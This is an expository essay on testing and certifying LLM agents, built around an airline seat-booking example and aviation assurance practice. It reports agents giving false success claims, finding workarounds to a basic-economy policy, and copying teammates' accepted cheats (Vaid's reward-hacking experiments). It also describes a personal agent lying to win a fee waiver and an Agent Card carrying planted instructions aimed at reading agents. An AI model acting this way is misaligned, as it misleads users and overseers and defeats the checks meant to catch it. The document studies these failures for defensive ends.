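Checking software can have faults of its own. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one, a typical integration fault. When τ-bench scores a run, it resets the database, applies the reference solution and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because τ-bench has already recorded the state the agent produced. But Chen's test software read the database again after each session, so it compared the reference solution with itself. The apparent success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%, and a different agent had the highest score.

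### Comparing related requests

Testers sometimes cannot specify a final state but know how the results of two requests should be related. A metamorphic relation is a property that involves at least two inputs to the same program and their outputs. For example, if a program labels the sentiment of a sentence, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. A tester can check this without knowing the correct label.

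*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing results instead of wording. One function changes the request, for example by rephrasing it, reordering its parts, adding irrelevant details or writing a date in another format. A second function defines how the final states should be related, which is usually that they should be equivalent. For example, both versions of a flight request should end with a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, whatever the agent says or does on the way. When Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2024 model, was tested on 20 tasks, its success rate fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with moderately altered ones.

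"Please move me to seat 14C" and "Is 14C free? I'd like to sit there instead" should leave the airline with the same record. Comparing the two records would catch the routing failure that a thousand repeats of the first message missed. It would not catch an agent that wrongly moved both customers to 41C, because the records would still match.

A relation can also describe a change to the request that should affect the result. If a customer adds a condition, the set of seats that the agent may book should shrink or stay the same. An agent that ignores conditions could book 17E both times without violating that relation. A tester who knows that no seat meets the condition can require the second request to end without a booking, but that test depends on knowing the right answer for that particular request.

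Someone also has to decide whether two requests are equivalent. A tester might add "my son is in 14B" to a request as an irrelevant detail, then wrongly count it as a failure when the agent asks whether the customer wants to sit with him.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads the transcript of a run and decides whether the agent did well. It can apply standards that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether a summary is fair, but its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong.

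Good LLM judges come close to people at deciding whether an agent completed its task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled transcripts of agents operating phone apps. Depending on the model and method, judges agreed with the final labels on 76% to 91% of transcripts. Two people labelling the same transcript separately agreed 88% of the time. They then settled their disagreements by discussion to produce the final labels, so the 91% figure does not mean that the best judge is better than a person. One model tended to be too strict and another too lenient.

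The judge's accuracy depends on what it has to decide. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared the judge's decisions with those of human graders and reports no errors on whether an agent had tapped or swiped as required. On questions of meaning, such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly, the judge was wrong 13% to 16% of the time.

The most important result for safety concerns side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares several judges with expert labels on 292 transcripts of web agents, using a combined score that reaches 100% only if a judge finds every case and raises no false alarms. General language models scored 84% to 90% at recognising agents that were repeating actions without making progress, but only 27% to 34% at recognising side effects. The exact figures are uncertain because the transcripts contained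 only 19 side effects and the judges saw no screenshots, but the gap is large.

Judges can also believe what an agent says about its own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service transcripts from τ²-bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent ended by claiming success. The five judges tested put too much trust in confident closing messages. Advani measured how often each judge rated a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65% with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification.

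A simple classifier trained on word counts scored 83% on tasks it had not seen. If staff reviewed only the tenth of conversations ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. But the classifier had learnt the vocabulary of particular services, and it scored below 70% when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

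Some of the apparent errors on airline tasks may come from the benchmark itself. If an agent cancels a basic economy ticket, books another and then truthfully tells the customer that her trip has new dates, the benchmark records a failure, and Advani's method could label the message a false claim. This problem cannot explain the whole result, because the judges also did poorly on a different benchmark, where they read lists of software calls.

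A judge that detects faults is of little use if the quality gate ignores its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the automatic quality gate caught none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all its notes about order confirmation under brand voice. The gate ignored those scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Its failure to catch any of the 23 defects therefore reflects how the developers had connected the judge more than what the judge could detect.

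Judges do better when people first write down what to look for. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges received grading notes listing the subgoals of each task. The paper reports agreement with human raters of 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Grading notes also leave the tester to decide part of what is correct, since the tester has to know in advance what a good result contains.

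A language-model judge can still be inconsistent when it compares answers with a written list of facts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited one such judge. Given identical input twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40.

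If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let a be the share of runs that the judge flags, s the share of bad runs that it flags, and c the share of good runs that it clears. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, estimates the true share of bad runs as

(a + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If a judge catches half the bad runs, clears 99% of the good ones and flags 5% of all runs, then about 8% of runs are bad. The same correction applies when the judge flags nothing. If it would miss half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 runs with no flags is about 2% instead of 1%.

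The correction requires the judge's error rates on transcripts from the agent under test. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the transcripts the judge reads, so testers generally cannot reuse them for another agent. A new agent that writes more confident closing messages might cause the same judge to make errors more often. After replacing an agent's model, testers would need people to label a new sample of transcripts.

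### Is a list of prohibited outcomes enough?

Safety engineers could reply that they do not need to know the best response to every request. For example, a hospital agent must not prescribe a fatal dose, whatever else it does. If the list of such outcomes is finite, testers can check for them without deciding what the ideal response would be.

This is right for many serious harms. It works when code can detect the harm in the data it reads and the harm is unacceptable whatever the reason, as with a dose above the absolute maximum, a payment above a limit or two passengers in one seat. Engineers can also make a good case that such a list is complete by working out the worst that each of the agent's tools could do, alone or in combination. The customer's wording and the agent's plan then matter much less, because the check applies to the outcome however the agent reaches it.

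The workarounds for basic economy tickets show why the list should contain outcomes instead of methods. The policy prohibited one method of changing a flight, and the agent found others. When Anthropic reworded the policy to prohibit changes by any method, the workarounds stopped. That rule would be harder to write as code, because a customer whose plans have changed may have good reason to cancel one trip and book another, and the database may then look the same as it does after a workaround.

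Many harms depend on context in this way. In one of Zhang, Wang and Lei's examples, a customer has a milky coffee in her basket. She asks what is in the basket, says that she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A milky coffee is a normal order, and only her mention of the allergy shows that it is dangerous here. It is unclear whether "anyway" means that she accepts the risk or that she has forgotten the coffee contains milk. Similarly, the same reply from an airline agent about where another passenger is sitting may help a family or a stalker.

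A prohibition broad enough to cover such cases also blocks legitimate work. In another set of tests with *NOMOS*, some legitimate tasks had the same structure as an attack, and the checks reduced the share of legitimate work completed by up to 76 percentage points.

Developers can sometimes turn the context into data. If a hospital keeps allergies in a structured record, code can compare every prescription with it. This works well for allergies already in the record. But when a patient mentions an allergy in conversation, an agent first has to notice the remark and record it. If it doesn't, the check finds an empty field and allows the prescription.

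Prohibitions on actions also miss harm from doing nothing, as when an agent never passes on a nurse's warning. A deadline can catch this if the system detects the warning. Cao and colleagues also point out that experts follow unwritten norms that are hard to specify. A list of prohibited outcomes can therefore support a strong claim about the harms it names, but not show that the system is safe in general.

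### Narrowing the task

If open-ended requests cause the trouble, the airline could accept fewer of them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* supports this approach. It notes that no standard assurance method covers a "generic" vehicle in every domain, and argues that engineers should likewise assess a general model for a defined use, without first trying to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

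The most thorough way to narrow the task is to replace conversation with a form. A customer would enter a confirmation number and choose a free seat from a map. Every input would then have a known range and one correct result, so ordinary testing would apply. Airlines have had such forms for years, but a mother can't use one to explain that she will change seats only to sit next to her son.

Removing tools is less restrictive because it narrows what the system can do without limiting what people can say. If the seat-booking agent can only propose seats, and the customer books one with a button, she can still describe what she wants in her own words. If the agents also have no tool for cancelling flights, nobody has to test what happens when they cancel one. The agents can still give harmful replies, however.

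The airline could also send unfamiliar requests to its staff. Suppose 80% of conversations are of kinds that it has tested thoroughly, and a filter mistakenly passes 5% of the rest to the agents. The agents would then receive unfamiliar requests in 1% of all conversations, and staff would handle 19%. A stricter filter would let fewer unfamiliar requests through, but it would also send staff more customers whom the agents could have helped.

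Operators of automated cars widen their domains as they gather evidence, for example by adding one city at a time. The airline could likewise add one kind of request at a time. Requests to sit near a relative would go to staff until the testers had agreed on how the agents should handle them and had run enough varied examples. For a safety-critical service, the operator would probably have to start with a much smaller share of requests than 80%, and would save less work as a result.

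## Partners and models that were not present when the system was tested

An airline can restrict its agents to requests it has tested, but the results still apply only to the agents that took part in the tests. The fifth premise behind a passed test is that the configuration that passed is the one that runs in service. This stops being true when a provider updates a model or another company's agent joins the conversation.

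### Why evidence belongs to a configuration

A configuration is the complete set of items that determine how a system behaves, each in a stated version. For an aircraft, the main record is the type design. The American definition of a type design, quoted by Peri in *Shop Talk*, starts with the drawings and specifications "necessary to define the configuration". For the airline workflow, the configuration would include each agent's model, the serving software and its settings, the English instructions, the tools, the permitted handoffs and the loop that runs the agents.

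A test result describes how a particular set of items behaved together. After someone replaces an item, the old result is evidence about the new system only if engineers can show that the replacement makes no relevant difference. NASA gives this as a reason for configuration control, which requires engineers to assess a change's effects in advance.

American aviation law also ties approval to the configuration. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Under eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements. Approval of a major engine change covers only one specific engine configuration unless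 the applicant shows that the change is compatible with others, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. These rules work because engineers can usually tell which areas a change affects. For example, a heavier seat bracket may put more load on the cabin floor but does not affect the radio.

### Three ways to leave the tested configuration

A provider may replace a known component without telling anyone. The airline's code requests a model by name, and the provider can serve a new model under that name. None of the airline's files change, so its records still show the tested configuration while the agents run on a different model.

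An unknown partner may want the same outcome as the airline but use a word differently. Suppose part of a passenger's trip is on another carrier, whose agent manages the seats for that flight. That agent replies that seat 14C is "held", meaning reserved for ten minutes. The airline's agent takes "held" to mean booked and tells the passenger the seat is booked.

A partner may also have its own goals. A passenger's personal agent, from yet another company, might try to get her the best seat at the lowest price. If airlines tend to waive the seat fee for parents who want to sit with a child, the agent may say she is travelling with a child even if she is not.

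Testers can treat a cooperative partner's mistakes as random and estimate how often they happen. But a partner with its own interests may look for mistakes in the system it deals with. For example, if an airline's agents wrongly waive a fee on 1% of attempts, a customer's personal agent that makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting the fee waived at least once.

### Pinning a model and retesting its replacement

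Operators usually protect against silent replacement by version pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers can also compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. Checking the hash at start-up would be like checking a software part number in an aircraft. A company that rents its model has to trust the provider's version label, and pinning the model may not fix the version of the serving software.

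The company could check whether the model had been replaced by sending the same test requests every day, but a small decline takes a long time to detect. By the formula in AgentAssay, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,500 runs of each version. At 20 requests a day, the runs of the new version would take about four months. Deterministic serving would make a replacement much easier to notice, because a different reply to a fixed request would show that something had changed, though not whether the new model was worse.

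Pinning also cannot last forever, because providers retire old versions. An operator that stays on an old version misses improvements, some of which may affect safety. When it changes models, it has to decide how much to retest. Unit tests of `update_seat` involve no model, so their results still hold. But by default each agent reads the whole conversation, so a new model behind the triage agent can change what the two specialists do. The "areas affected" therefore include every agent that reads the new model's text, even if that agent has not changed. Nobody can show in advance that the effect on those agents is negligible, so an operator that followed aviation's definitions would have to treat a new model as a major change.

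The operator can first run the new model beside the old one. Ordinary code sends the new model copies of real requests and discards its tool calls, and staff compare what it would have done with what the old model did. This puts no customer at risk, but as with replaying a recorded run, the comparison is valid only until the new model acts differently from the old one.

### Counting the combinations

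If the airline adds a refund agent and an agent that reviews replies, it will have five roles. Allowing any of four models in each role gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible configurations. If two versions of each model are in use, each role has eight options, and there are 32,768 configurations. Adding one outside agent, chosen from ten, would multiply either figure by ten.

Pairwise testing needs fewer configurations because it requires only that every combination of models in any two roles appear in at least one test. Five roles form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of models, for a total of 160. Each configuration covers ten of these combinations, so the airline needs at least 16 configurations, and 16 are enough if they are chosen suitably. If each configuration needs 300 runs, the total falls from 307,200 runs to 4,800. At $5 a run, testing costs $24,000 instead of about $1.5 million.

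Pairwise testing assumes that a fault depends on the models in at most two roles. The same 16 configurations cover only a quarter of the 640 combinations of models in three roles, and covering them all takes at least 64 configurations. A pairwise plan could easily miss a fault that occurs only when a careless triage model, a literal-minded booking model and a lenient reviewer are used together.

For models on an approved list, pairwise testing is still a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and a team that suspects interactions between three roles can run the larger plan. But the method needs a list of options for each role, which is a problem for outside partners because nobody has a list of the personal agents that passengers will use next year.

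### How agents behave after a teammate cheats

Untested combinations would matter less if an agent that obeys its rules when working alone also obeyed them in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with six commercial models in 17 preregistered experiments, totalling 20,111 agent runs. Vaid studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

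Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. Agents in a team could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, which only a cheating program could do.

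| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These rows come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still broke the rule. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works. Seeing a working method would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

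Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Instructions also affected cheating. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammate's work to copy. A component test could therefore miss most of the problem if it leaves out one sentence of the instructions used in service.

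Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours can influence each other in both directions, so this difference does not isolate the effect of exposure, but the experiments with planted records do isolate it. On one problem, 30% of the agents were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, there was no cheating in 3,055 runs. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

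The results still undermine the common inference that a component that passes tests alone will behave the same way in a larger system. The model and the rule against cheating were the same whether an agent worked alone or saw a teammate's cheat, so neither version pinning nor a long series of clean solo runs would have revealed the danger. The failure was most likely when a teammate cheated, a check accepted the cheat and the next agent's model tended to copy it. Pairwise tests may not include this combination of three roles.

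Testers can check each agent separately for this weakness by giving it a badly behaved stand-in for its team. Vaid's planted record, a file with a cheat in it, was such a stand-in. But testers tend to write stand-ins that behave well. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) shows that a component can pass its tests against ideal stand-ins and still break the system's guarantee when it meets the real components. For example, the seat-booking agent might work perfectly with a seat map that is always current. But the real map's contract allows it to be up to a minute old, and another passenger may have taken the seat in that minute.

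Avionics engineers prevent many unwanted influences by partitioning, which stops programs that share a computer from interfering with each other. Rushby's *Just-In-Time Certification* explains that components then keep their properties when combined. Agents that read each other's work cannot be isolated this way, because the text they need for cooperation can also spread a bad example. An operator could remove rejected work from the shared record, but Vaid did not test whether that stops the spread.

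### Moving some of the checks to run time

Engineers dealt with unknown partners before language models existed. Schneider writes in *Safety in Open Systems* that established safety methods assume the system and its context are completely known, and that engineers can no longer assume this.

The most familiar response is interoperability testing, in which engineers connect independently built products and check that they work together. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes tools that do this for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. One tool shows the raw messages and reports whether they follow the protocol. Another checks the project's software kits for different programming languages. These tests can catch a mismatch between protocol versions, such as a task status written as `working` in version 0.3 and `TASK_STATE_WORKING`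 in 1.0. They would not catch the misunderstanding about the "held" seat, because both agents sent valid messages.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed carrying out part of certification while the system runs. The argument for safety takes the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the system S meets the requirement R. Engineers establish the argument before the system enters service, and software then monitors the assumptions. If one fails, the software can log the fact or start a recovery. Rushby intends this as an addition to testing before service, which already works well for anticipated conditions.

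The airline could monitor the age of the seat map, the hash of a model it runs itself and a partner's protocol version, but not whether a personal agent reports the passenger's wishes accurately. Aircraft software also relies on some assumptions that can't be monitored directly. In 2005, the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth reacted to essentially random data after a sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby notes that a monitor could not have checked that assumption directly, because detecting a faulty sensor is not always possible.

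For such cases, Rushby suggests comparing the program's behaviour with what engineers saw in tests. A monitor could record which tool calls followed which during testing, and raise an alarm at any new sequence. It would probably also raise an alarm when an agent correctly handled an unusual request. Reacting automatically to a false alarm can be dangerous. In 1997, software on an Airbus A300 rejected the aircraft's real roll rate as implausible and reset part of the system. The displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover control.

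Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for products that connect in the field. A farmer may attach one company's baler to another company's tractor, and the baler then controls the tractor's speed and steering. Because testing every pairing would be impractical, experts examine each machine in advance and issue a certificate with several guarantees, each of which holds under certain conditions. A condition may be a requirement on the partner, such as a guarantee that the tractor won't accelerate by itself from a standstill. It may also be run-time evidence, such as satellite positioning data that places the machines far from any houses. When the machines connect, software evaluates the conditions as true-or-false formulas, starting with the machines whose guarantees don't depend on others. The baler then receives the highest level of automation whose conditions are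 true.

A certificate for the seat-booking agent might allow it to change a seat if

(the partner has a certificate for relaying consent) or (the passenger has confirmed the seat on the airline's website),

and otherwise only to suggest one. Ordinary code can check the confirmation. The partner's certificate would be much harder to issue. Makers of farm machinery have common standards from which they can define each guarantee precisely, but Ghumare notes that A2A describes an agent's skills only by names, tags and examples, with no defined meaning. A guarantee about consent would also have to be a measured error rate, and the cheating experiments show how far an agent's behaviour can shift in different company. Experts would need to repeat the measurement whenever the partner's maker changed its model.

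### What agent protocols verify about a partner

A conditional safety certificate comes from experts who have examined the product. But under the A2A protocol, an agent's operator writes its Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. Google published the protocol in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

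| What the airline would want to know | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the card? | An optional signature |
| Which organisation is behind it? | A link to a signing key, whose owner the airline must decide whether to trust |
| Is the caller who it claims to be? | Standard login methods, if the airline requires them |
| What may the caller do? | A decision for the airline |
| Does the request stay within the passenger's instructions? | No standard evidence |
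| Can the agent do what its card lists? | No proof |

According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building kit AG2, signing a card and checking its signature are separate choices, both optional. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that A2A specifies how callers prove their identity but leaves each operator to decide what callers may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a task request also doesn't include the limits of the caller's authority, so the receiver cannot recognise a request that exceeds them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that neither A2A nor MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, provides a way to prove that declared capabilities match the actual ones.

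A card can also contain text meant to influence the agent that reads it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read them all and classified 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent and included an instruction to readers that its product "should be the top recommendation".

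Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then used language models to judge the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrustworthy cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129 good ones, which would make it nearly useless for deciding which agents to admit. Detection rates on a set of invented malicious or suspicious cards ranged from 26% to 92% across nine models.

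If a card falsely states, in plain and modest language, that a personal agent confirms every seat with its user, even a perfect judge of cards could not detect the error from the text. The airline could send the agent trial requests, but the results would cover only the version that answered them, and the agent's maker could replace that version the next day.

### Seven conditions for a chain of controls

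An airline that cannot verify its partner can still control which actions reach its tools. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) set out conditions under which separate security controls protect the whole route from a request to its effect. They assume that the language model may propose any action, including harmful ones.

In their main example, a policy check approves a payment to a merchant's alias. The next component looks up the alias, substitutes an attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature is genuine and the tool is allowed, but no component has checked that the approved recipient and the final one are the same. Zheng and Yang give seven conditions that together rule out such gaps:

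1. The chain starts with a signed grant from a trusted source, which limits what the task may do.
2. Earlier stages have established everything that each stage assumes.
3. A security-critical value stays the same, or changes only in a permitted way that a trusted party has confirmed.
4. No stage gains authority without a new grant, and a value from an untrusted source can enter a protected field only with signed approval for that exact value.
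5. The permit names the exact action that the tool will carry out.
6. Immediately before acting, the last component checks that the permit is still valid and unused.
7. Every route to the effect passes through such a check.

Zheng and Yang prove that when these conditions hold, every protected effect has a complete and valid chain of authorisation, provided that nobody can forge a signature or produce two records with the same hash. Suppose the passenger signs a grant that lets her personal agent choose any available seat in rows 10 to 20 at no extra cost. A request for a paid seat in row 2 fails, whatever justification accompanies it. But if the rebooking tool can also assign seats and does not require a permit, the seventh condition fails and the protection is lost.

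Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, tested their program on 32 kinds of fault in each of four domains, with 20 variants of each, or 2,560 attacks in total. None caused a harmful effect. With the best incomplete set of controls, which combined a policy check with a permit for the exact final action, 65.6% of the attacks succeeded. The full program also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. These results show that the program enforces its conditions against faults its own developers designed, but they don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The test software supplied the harmful actions directly, so no language model was involved.

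The conditions protect the chain of authority but cannot ensure that its contents are true. If a trusted component records "She is fine with moving" as consent to any seat, the system will pass that mistake unchanged to `update_seat`. Zheng and Yang acknowledge this limit.

They also recommend a review and new compatibility tests after any change to the rules, and their program rejects permits issued under an older policy. An airline could extend this to its models by identifying the tested configuration in each permit, so that `update_seat` would refuse a call from an untested configuration. This would work only for components whose versions the airline can verify, which excludes the personal agent.

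### Treating a personal agent as another customer

The airline already serves strangers without certifying them, including some who exaggerate to get a better seat. It could treat a personal agent as another customer. The agent would then be part of the conditions of use, and the airline would not need to include it in the tested configuration.

Giving the personal agent the same access as the passenger is a good basis for the design. If code applies the same fees and seat rules to both, the agent cannot get anything that those rules would deny her. Tests with human customers would still not show how the airline's agents respond to the personal agent, because it can send far more messages and word them in ways that people would not. Limiting it to three attempts per booking is an easy way to remove some of this difference. The limit would reduce its chance of avoiding the fee from 87% after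 200 attempts to 3%.

Consent is harder to establish when a personal agent speaks for the passenger. "She is fine with moving" could be another company's summary of a conversation that the airline never saw. The airline could ask the passenger to confirm seat 17E on her phone, but she may be using an agent to avoid such questions. A signed grant for "14A or 14C, at no extra cost" would let her answer once, in terms that ordinary code can check.

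## Practices that do not depend on the broken assumptions

Code can check a seat against a signed grant even if nobody knows how the personal agent reached its decision. Several older safety practices also do not depend on the five assumptions behind a passed test. Certification engineers have looked for such practices in aviation by asking which DO-178C objectives a neural network can meet.

### Sorting the objectives of DO-178C

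In a 2021 conference paper on low-criticality software, Dmitriev and colleagues found that the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealing with the certification authority hardly depend on the technology. They concluded that a machine-learning system could meet these objectives at any assurance level. They found difficulties mainly in traceability and test coverage, which require engineers to understand what each part of the implementation is for.

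Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then moved from Level D to Level C. Their system finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft camera. It can warn the crew, or trigger automatic braking, if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval. The study covered 23 of the objectives that Level C adds, from DO-178C and a supplement on model-based development. It left out the objectives for source code and supporting processes such as planning, which ordinary methods can meet.

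| How the study dealt with the objective | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | The written requirements are verifiable |
| Tested the network model instead of the final code | 4 | The executable code complies with the low-level requirements |
| Justified it by the system's architecture | 5 | The tests cover every statement |

The detailed list gives the architecture as the reason for only four of the last five. The exception is coverage of data and control coupling, which Dmitriev and colleagues considered achievable by traditional methods but left out of the study. The other four require someone to read the implementation. Engineers would have to identify requirements that the network had introduced, trace its low-level requirements to higher ones, and show that tests covered the low-level requirements and the code.

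### Two networks and a monitor

Architectural mitigation means arranging a system so that a fault in one part cannot cause the hazard by itself, so engineers need less evidence about that part. In the runway-sign system, two different networks detect signs in the images, and a safety monitor compares their outputs. If both detect the same sign in nearly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

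The monitor decides whether the places match by comparing the boxes that each network draws around the sign. It divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts values of at least 0.32. For example, if two boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, they overlap on 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, giving 0.33, which just passes.

A wrong sign can get through only if both networks make matching mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore argue that each network needs only Level D evidence, even though the whole system is Level C. The monitor is ordinary code that engineers can trace and cover.

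This arrangement suits the task. Each sign has one correct reading, so a short program can compare two answers. If the system withholds its output, the pilots can still look at the sign. The developers were also able to make the networks differ by using different designs, programming languages and people, and by training them on images from different flight simulators.

There is less evidence that the networks fail on different signs. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They report how closely the two networks' boxes matched, but not how often both misread the same sign. Their traceability table covers 552 images, 48 of them in snow. Even if the networks shared no mistakes on these, the rate of shared mistakes could be as high as 0.5%.

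A regulator might also reject the argument. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA does not lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component merely because it is part of a larger system. It is unclear whether this rules out a reduction based on two dissimilar networks, but a developer could not count on one.

### What the aviation regulators cover so far

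The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. Engineers can assess a learned system before it enters service and reassess each new version. They cannot do this for every version of a learning system, so the FAA regards learning systems as a research topic. The AIA, an American aerospace industry association, makes the same distinction and describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic.

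An agent does not fit neatly into either category. The airline's models have fixed weights, so an agent that starts every conversation afresh counts as learned. But if it keeps notes on past customers and reads them later, its behaviour can change in service even though its weights do not. Reading teammates' work can also change an agent's behaviour, as it did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. To keep an agent in the learned category, an operator would have to clear its memory between tasks or control the stored text as part of the configuration.

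The FAA develops its methods through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe a project involving that company's small neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at Level D because the pilot makes the decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with existing regulations.

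EASA's November 2025 proposal sets out a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the framework applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and a later extension will cover generative AI, which includes language models. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

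In June 2026, EASA also published a draft concept paper, which is guidance and not law. According to EASA (2026), the paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present during the operation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that the paper includes language models, allows ready-made ones under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation, and places artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can currently certify. In an overview for a conference that September, EASA (2026) mentioned language models only as an emerging topic for discussion and did not mention agents.

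The American and European standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft, describes a first edition that covers only supervised learning systems that do not adapt in service, up to Level C. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Most current language models would fall outside the first edition, because developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. A report on how to extend the standard to reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

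Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more evidence about the finished model. A company that rents a model for its agent can test the model but usually cannot inspect its training data, so the FAA's approach would be easier to follow, though not completely. The FAA wants developers to measure a model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, which the airline could do for listed kinds of request. The FAA also wants the data to cover the whole range of valid inputs, which the airline could not show for everything a customer might write.

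### One hazard worked through STPA

Engineers analyse hazards before testing, so the analysis does not require the system to behave repeatably. They can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. Engineers name the losses and hazards, draw the controllers with their actions and feedback, look for unsafe control actions, and ask what could cause each one.

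In the airline workflow, the loss might be that the mother in 12C gives up her aisle seat and still cannot sit with her son. The hazard is a booking record with a seat she has not accepted. The seat-booking agent controls that record by calling `update_seat`. Its feedback consists of the triage agent's summary, the seat map and the sentence that the tool returns. The third step considers four ways in which the call could be unsafe:

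| The call to `update_seat` is | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent tells her that she has 14C but never calls the tool |
| Made when it is unsafe | The agent books 17E, which she has not accepted |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent books a seat before she has answered its question |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent moves two members of a family of three and ends the conversation |

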